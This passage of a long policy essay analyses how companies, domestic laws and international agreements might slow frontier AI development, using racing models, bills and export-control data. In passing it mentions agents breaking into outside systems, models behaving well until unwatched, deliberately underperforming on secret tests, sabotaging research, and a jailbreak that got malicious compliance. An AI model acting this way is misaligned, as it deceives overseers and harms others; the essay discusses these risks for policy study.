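The model leaves out two ways audits might slow companies down. An auditor could find a fault that takes months to fix, and a board committee could halt training until it was fixed. Audits could also reassure rivals that nobody is secretly speeding up, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, and the audits cover controls rather than pace. Asking auditors to tell the other signatories how fast each company is moving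 would take only a small change to the Accord's text, and might slow the race more than stricter controls would.

### Can a company's structure protect its promises?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and the law gives directors wide discretion. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024. The change became public more than a year later.

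Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. This protection is stronger because the trustees can replace directors who neglect safety. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power can be ineffective in practice. In November 2023, the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom had shares at stake, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. A board that tried to stop a profitable training run might face a similar revolt.

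OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation now appoints the board of the commercial company. A safety committee can halt a release. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. Unlike most company promises, these terms have an outside enforcer. Even so, the structure did not prevent the attacks of summer 2026. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors, which limits the power of an independent board committee there.

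Public shareholders can also put pressure on a company not to slow down. If a listed company slows down and its share price falls, its employees' shares lose value and raising money for chips becomes harder. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors then.

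Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. Its leaked prospectus had set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them, but they can still sell their shares. Within two weeks of listing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and its new shareholders did not prevent it. Listing may also make a company's promises more credible, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, including about safety.

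### Whose interests does self-regulation serve?

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, rejects the approach altogether. After the spring's alarm over Mythos, it said that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

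Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Courts may soon test liability. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack argue that the company is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. Large damages would give companies a reason to be careful even before new rules are passed. But courts can order damages only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

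Another criticism is that leading companies promote safety rules to keep out competitors, a form of regulatory capture. The Accord gives some support to this criticism, because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards that others may have to follow. Rules on audits and paperwork favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. A limit on frontier capability, however, restrains the leaders first and lets smaller companies catch up. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of capture, and a general slowdown would suit Anthropic. That is a good reason to examine its proposals in detail, but a rule can help both its sponsors and the public.

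Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, and a joint limit on new models might count as such an agreement. Arguing that the limit protects the public is a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

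On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The case may be weak, because executives can each say they favour slowing down without having agreed to do it, but it could still make companies more reluctant to discuss limits with each other.

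Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies already share test methods and set safety standards, and under Justice Department guidance, qualifying joint research and standard-setting should be judged by weighing their benefits against harm to competition. An agreement on how fast to develop AI is much riskier. Gan distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies could also use private safety talks to discuss prices or customers.

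Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The administration seems unlikely to bring a case. In March, a White House economic official said that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But even with guidance and a friendly administration, private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. A law that set the limit would largely avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

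## Can domestic law change how frontier AI is built?

A law can set one limit for every developer in a country, so no company falls behind a domestic rival by obeying it. How much a law changes depends on what it acts on:

- Information laws make companies tell the government or the public about their safety plans, tests and accidents.
- Liability laws make companies pay for harm that their AI causes.
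- Permission laws let the government decide whether a company may train or release a model.
- Speed laws limit how fast companies may make their models more capable.

In Gan's racing model, most of the danger comes from the speed that companies choose, and only speed laws control that directly. But nearly all the frontier AI laws that legislators have passed so far are information laws.

### What the existing laws require

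California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

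New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required companies to test models that pose "systemic risk", reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, so the Act is partly a permission law.

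SB 53 makes a company's published promises legally binding, but the company still writes them and can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy the month after the law took effect.

There is little evidence yet of what these laws have achieved. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law has probably done more to preserve frameworks than to create them. California collects incident reports but will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. No fine against a frontier developer under any of these laws seems to have become public. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous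 and that the safeguards didn't apply. The companies that delayed releases in 2026 made that decision themselves, and none cited these laws as the reason.

The laws may also miss important accidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that most of the incidents the state laws list involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. If a model broke into another company's systems without doing such harm, the break-in might not count unless the model also deceived its developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, has a broader definition that includes any loss of control, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

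Another bill would monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. This is the development that most worries the AI Futures Project. Monitoring it would help a regulator know when to slow companies down, but the regulator would need another law to give it that power.

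### Making companies pay for harm

Liability gives a company a reason to spend money on precautions that cost less than they save in expected damages. Under the usual negligence rule, victims have to prove that the company was careless, which is hard when experts disagree about what careful training looks like. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill would seem to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

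Other legislators want AI developers to face less liability. The RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

Compulsory insurance would make AI companies pay regular premiums to cover rare, large losses. Insurers would have reason to inspect companies and charge careless ones more. They would also partly decide who could build frontier AI, because a company that nobody would insure couldn't operate. American nuclear plants have a similar system. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and all the operators share the cost of a larger accident, up to about $16 billion.

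Both approaches work badly when the harm is larger than anyone can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it has 1% of the incentive it should have. Insurers don't have $100 trillion either, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue. In Gan's racing model, a catastrophe already destroys the value of all three companies, so making them liable for it wouldn't add to their losses.

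In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in which courts would add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. If the same carelessness caused 1,000 small accidents for every $100 trillion catastrophe, each small accident would cost the company an extra $100 billion, which it could afford. But the court would have to estimate that ratio with no past catastrophes to learn from, and American courts rarely uphold punitive damages of at least ten times the compensation. Liability is therefore better suited to ordinary accidents, although precautions against those may also prevent some disasters.

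### Who could stop a dangerous model?

A permission law applies before a model causes harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants companies to put them through technical tests and audits, and the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fails. He previously preferred transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

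A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was much narrower. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

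*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model, and the judge would have to consider how blocking it would harm the company, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws.

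The word "imminent" may be the draft's biggest weakness, because the government would have little evidence of imminent danger from a misaligned model that behaves well until it no longer has to. The July version of FRONTIER used the same figures for deaths and damage but required only a "foreseeable and material risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The three main proposals now in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

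| | FRONTIER, as revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control over releases | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
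| Power over the pace of development | None that the sponsors have emphasised | None that the sponsors have emphasised | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in the resources behind it |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill without a Republican co-leader | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

The proposals differ most in how they would treat models that companies use only internally, for example to build the next model. SAFE AI would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the regulator require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

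None of the three is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. Even if SAFE AI passed, only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later, which is as long as a full-speed takeoff lasts in Gan's model.

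### Four ways to limit speed

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could start pacing AI development now with little preparation. It offers four options and suggests starting with the simplest.

A pause, which the Project treats as a stopgap, would stop all improvements to frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers and having auditors check what each data centre runs. A company could cheat by training on chips it secretly rents through another firm. It could also legally keep working on better algorithms with pen and paper, then advance quickly once the pause ended.

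The second option is the rule mentioned earlier, which reserves at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. The company would have to publish all the code and results from that 25%, with few exceptions, so using it for capability research would give secrets to rivals. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A rough calculation with Gan's formulas suggests that if companies obeyed this rule throughout the takeoff period, the period would last about 33 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 10%. As before, the result depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the danger.

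Companies could evade the rule by selling compute to a friendly customer that does AI research for them. A percentage also doesn't limit the total, so a company that doubles its chips can double its research compute without breaking the rule. To catch this, the Project would have the government adjust the shares using a combined capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some secret tests. A company couldn't prepare for secret tests, but it could still train a model to do badly on purpose.

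Under the third option, companies could use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. In Gan's model, a nine-month lag would stretch the takeoff period to roughly two years. Auditors would need to know when each model finished training and what staff used it for. Staff could pass off research done with a new model as product work, and a customer could use the model for research and sell the results to the company.

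The fourth option is a ceiling on risk, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's work is. The Project considers this the best system if the government can run it well. A company with strong evidence that its work is safe could move faster, and companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. But the estimates would be subjective. Companies could look for lenient assessors, and officials could pressure assessors to favour or punish a particular company.

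The Project's example of a ceiling, a 1% existential risk per month for each company, would allow a total risk of about 17% over 18 months from one company and about 42% from three. A government that wanted a safe outcome to be much more likely than not would need a lower ceiling or a single limit for the whole industry.

On 7 December, a California senator introduced SB 27, a bill that includes two of these ideas. It would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that the waiting period would restart whenever a company changed the model's weights, so the company couldn't avoid the rule by continuing to improve an "old" model. The limits would apply from April 2027 to companies that spend more than $1 billion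 a year on frontier research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring groups.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers to wait for evidence of danger. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what level. A company that crossed that threshold would then have a financial reason to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety work. Waiting would cost less if the danger never appeared, but it would work only if someone noticed in time that a company had crossed the threshold.

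Amodei combines several of these approaches in the five principles for legislation that he published in November:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Companies must put their models through testing and auditing.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
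5. The government must be able to pace the frontier as a whole.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait is at least three times as long. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, which makes his outline much stronger than Anthropic's October draft. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

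### Would the law protect the public or the leading companies?

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that critics called a federal draft from June "a giveaway to the AI industry", mainly because it blocked state laws. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports FRONTIER's outside audits. That support may look suspicious too, because audit rules favour large companies.

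Most of the laws and bills exempt small companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July version of FRONTIER required an annual audit only from developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up below those levels would have lighter duties. But a small company with a very efficient training method could build a dangerous model while remaining exempt from most of the rules.

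### Can governments judge frontier AI?

Companies know much more about their models than officials do. Under one proposed framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI couldn't block the release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a rule would be limited by CAISI's ability to keep up. It also gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident.

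Outside auditors could supply the missing expertise, but they would have a conflict of interest if the companies they audit paid them. Anthropic's October draft let companies pay their evaluators and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The July version of FRONTIER would have had the government license auditors. SAFE AI would avoid the conflict of interest by using government evaluators, but the government would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more.

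### Could a government misuse the power to halt AI?

A president with the power to block a model could use that power against a company that had criticised him, or to force the company to help the military. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns but didn't define them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. So the executive can already restrict AI without a new safety law. A statute with clear grounds for blocking a model and a right of appeal might limit the executive's power as well as add to it.

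Anthropic's draft tried to prevent abuse by requiring a court order first, which could take too long in an emergency. Congress could instead let officials block a model immediately, with the block expiring after two weeks unless a judge confirmed it. A wrongly blocked company would lose two weeks of revenue, but a dangerous model would be out of use during the hearing. Officials would have less room for favouritism under an automatic limit, such as a cap on research compute, than if they judged each model individually.

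### What if the rules go out of date?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, as algorithms improve, dangerous models take less compute to train, so a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers a smaller share of them.

One answer is to let a regulator update the rules, as SAFE AI would. SB 27 would let the government change the bill's limits over time. Anthropic's draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so stronger rules would have needed another act of Congress. But a regulator that can quickly tighten the rules can also loosen them or use them against a company it dislikes.

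In *RTFB*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27, but says that a year ago he would have feared that the government would apply such a law badly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and considers it riskier to wait for a better law.

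## What happens if one country slows down and its rival does not?

An American law can bind every developer in the United States but none in China, the only other country whose companies are close to the frontier. Leavy (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's September proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and politicians of both parties make similar objections.

### The case for staying ahead

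Some people want the United States to lead because they think AI will decide who holds power. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that in a race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) as the essence of the view they oppose. According to Lawfare, Senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China and "outrace them in innovation".

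Others want a lead for the sake of safety, because a country that is a year ahead can spend some of that year on safety research and still finish first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that tighter policy could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei wants a lead as well as a slowdown, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

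The argument also depends on the rival being less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When American officials applied a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse but weak evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of its AI. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, though Chinese companies may have had similar undisclosed incidents.

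A national lead also doesn't give any particular company time to spare. If three American companies are level with each other and a year ahead of China, any one of them that slows down can still lose to the other two. To use the lead, all three have to slow down together, which takes a domestic rule or an agreement among the companies.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to his takeoff model. The follower's progress each month is

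own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas to the follower. It closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap every month. Gan sets the follower six months behind and assumes that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project.

A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows why the two figures differ. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 16.6 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.2 from diffusion. If the leader moves at the same speed, the gap stays at 100 points, which is six months of progress. If the leader stops, the follower's own research continues as before, but diffusion still closes only 13.2% of whatever gap is left. After six months, 31 points remain. With less and less to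 copy, the follower takes another six months to close them. In general, it catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132, which gives 12 months.

In the full model, where research speeds up over time, δ is 10.6% and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan infers it from the two assumed figures, and it changes substantially when they do. In the simplified model, with the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%.

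The 12 months are also the longest the leader can pause before the follower overtakes it. If the leader uses all 12 for safety research, the global probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. But this uses up its entire lead, so it has no time left to deal with a surprise.

A slowdown can last longer if the leader keeps moving at least as fast as the follower's own research. That takes only about 0.9% of the leader's compute. A much lower share, 0.06%, would suit three American companies acting together, but at that level the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

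A leader that is overtaken might regain its lead. If the leader paused for three years while the follower raced, the follower would go ahead but then have nobody to copy. The leader would restart with much more compute and still finish first, in month 40. The danger is that the follower might use its temporary lead, for example to gain a military advantage.

### When a domestic limit raises the global risk

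Gan then tests several domestic rules while the follower races at full speed. Two of them reduce the leader's own probability of catastrophe but increase the global probability. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's probability from 75% to 65% but raises the global probability from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes companies do AI research with older models lowers the leader's probability to 68% and raises the global probability to 87%.

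| Rule for the leader | Global catastrophe probability | Part from the leader | Part from the follower | Global probability if the follower carries on after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 70% of compute for customers, 25% for safety, 5% for capability | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
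| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute for customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| AI research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The timing of the delay explains most of the difference. The ceiling and the older-models rule both slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to nearly catch up, which leaves two very dangerous programmes instead of one. A pause at the start delays the leader while both countries' models are still fairly safe, and fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period.

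The 70–25–5 split is the AI Futures Project's second option. By the rough calculation given earlier, it would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 10% if there were no foreign rival. With a rival, the probability is 41%, and most of that risk comes from the follower. California's SB 27 combines a compute limit with a version of the older-models rule. Gan tests the older-models rule at only one strength, so a short wait might do much less harm than the wait shown in the table.

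Three assumptions matter most. The follower races regardless of what the leader does. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. And as soon as one country finishes the takeoff period, neither country poses a danger any longer, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. Under this last assumption, any delay by the leader postpones the end of the danger.

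In the last column, the follower instead continues until it finishes too. Catastrophe is then almost certain in a race, so the ceiling and the older-models rule can hardly make things worse. But the other rules also help much less, because the leader's care does not make the follower's models safe.

Better safety work in the follower country helps in that case. With a 12-month pause by the leader, the global probability falls from 94% to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the follower instead keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the probability falls to 47%. A leader that pauses therefore has a selfish reason to give away its safety research.

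### Would slowing American companies slow Chinese ones too?

The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because American companies would have weaker models and worse algorithms for Chinese companies to copy or steal. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, notes that some people who warn of China overtaking America also say that Chinese progress depends on American models. For instance, the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says that Chinese developers cannot train state-of-the-art models independently. If that is right, China would struggle to overtake an America that slowed down, at least for a while.

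Gan's model already includes this effect. When the leader stops, the follower initially keeps gaining on it at the old speed, then slows as there is less to copy. The effect is weaker if the follower does more of its own research, as these results for a follower that starts six months behind show:

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research compared with the leader's | Months needed to catch a stopped leader |
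|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |

The 12-month figure may be too long. In Gan's model, a follower whose own research runs at 0.13 of the leader's speed has 1.7% of the leader's compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has about five times China's compute. A follower with 20% of the leader's compute would do its own research at about 0.45 of the leader's speed and catch up in about seven and a half months. This comparison uses national totals, though, and a Chinese company may have a smaller or larger share of its country's chips than an American one does.

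China might also not be racing to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as staying a year or two behind in models while moving faster to put AI into robots, drones and weapons. With that plan, China would have less reason to speed up if America slowed down. It would also have less reason to spend money on preventing a loss of control, because it wouldn't expect one.

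### Does racing weaken the safety work it is meant to protect?

People who favour racing often say that alignment research needs the most advanced models, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two replies. First, much safety research consists of tests and audits, which, as in Carlsmith's framework, are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping. Second, racing gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it.

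The second reply fits Gan's model, in which safety knowledge builds up month by month. It would fail if stronger models sped up safety research by as much as they shortened the time available. The first reply applies to a country that races to the end, but less well to one that builds a lead in order to stop later. Anthropic's paper proposes building such a lead, partly by slowing China down instead of speeding America up.

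Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning is worth as much as people think. AI may give its owner decisive military power only if rivals are far behind, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres to avoid falling that far behind. Bauschard (2026) similarly asks in *The Race to What?* how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

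Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game. In the version that favours racing, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is better whatever the rival does. To account for the extra risks of a race and a smaller prize, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, because it gets 3 either way.

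That conclusion depends on an exact tie. If racing alone were worth slightly more than 3, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. In both versions, a country whose rival is certain to race does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they think a rival's decision is never certain and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Their evidence that no such race had begun dates from 2025. For example, many leading models were openly available then. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves.

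### How large is the lead?

Estimates of the performance gap between American and Chinese models vary widely, partly because they use different units. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

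These percentages can't be converted directly into months. When models approach the top score on a test, the gap between their scores shrinks even if one model is still well ahead. Comparisons of released models also leave out models that American companies have held back.

The American lead seems to be between a few months and a year. Anthropic estimated in May that it was at least several months, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). Gan's figure of six months is reasonable on this evidence, while Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a target the United States has not yet reached.

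### Can export controls and security lengthen it?

Export controls on chips slow the follower's own research. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, but the shortage is hard to dispute because Chinese executives complain about it too.

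A lead in chips doesn't give a country an equally large lead in models. The AI Futures Project explains that America's chips are divided among many companies, with Google holding only about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5% to 10%. China could therefore narrow the gap by concentrating its chips in one project.

Chinese developers also narrow the gap through distillation, in which a company sends another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and trains its own model on the answers. Chris McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that this lets a company skip a large part of an expensive training process. He notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation, but the model could also have learned this from the many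 Claude conversations posted online.

In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. It is less clear how much distillation matters. Anthropic names it as one of three reasons Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones, along with talented researchers and loopholes in the export controls.

Gan estimates how much time different measures would add to the 12 months a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and how far the global risk would fall if the leader used that extra time to pause for longer.

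| Measure | Catch-up time | Global catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion helps most, but the measures differ in size, and Gan doesn't estimate their costs. In the simplified version of the model, a 10% cut in diffusion and a 10% cut in own research each add about 0.6 months. Either falls far short of the year or two Anthropic hopes for.

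Gan's follower also learns gradually, whereas a thief could take a finished model all at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Reaching even the fourth would take more than a few months. Until then, one theft could erase a lead of any length. The leader would also need to keep its training methods secret while publishing its safety research, which is difficult when the same work contributes to both.

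A longer lead might affect whether China agrees to slow down too. Anthropic thinks safety talks would go best if America were far ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so America may have to offer to give up part of its lead or threaten China with something worse.

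## Could states agree to slow down, and check each other?

If America and China slowed down together, neither would have to fear that the other was using the time to overtake it. But each would need a good reason to sign an agreement and a way to check whether the other was keeping to it.

### When is stopping in a country's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a country always gains by racing depends on how bad the countries think a catastrophe would be. The paper is replying to sceptics who say that an agreement is impossible because each country gains by racing whatever the other does.

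In the model, one country is ahead of another, and each chooses whether to race or pause. If a racing country builds superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A country that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to beat a rival that races. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1, the loser gets nothing.

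If its rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and racing against a paused rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^B. If the rival races, pausing is still better when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Suppose that the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and racing against a paused rival makes the odds of winning 4.5 times as good. Each country should then pause if its rival does, as long as C is above 1.6. It should pause even if its rival races when C is above 8.9. These cutoffs create four "strategic worlds":

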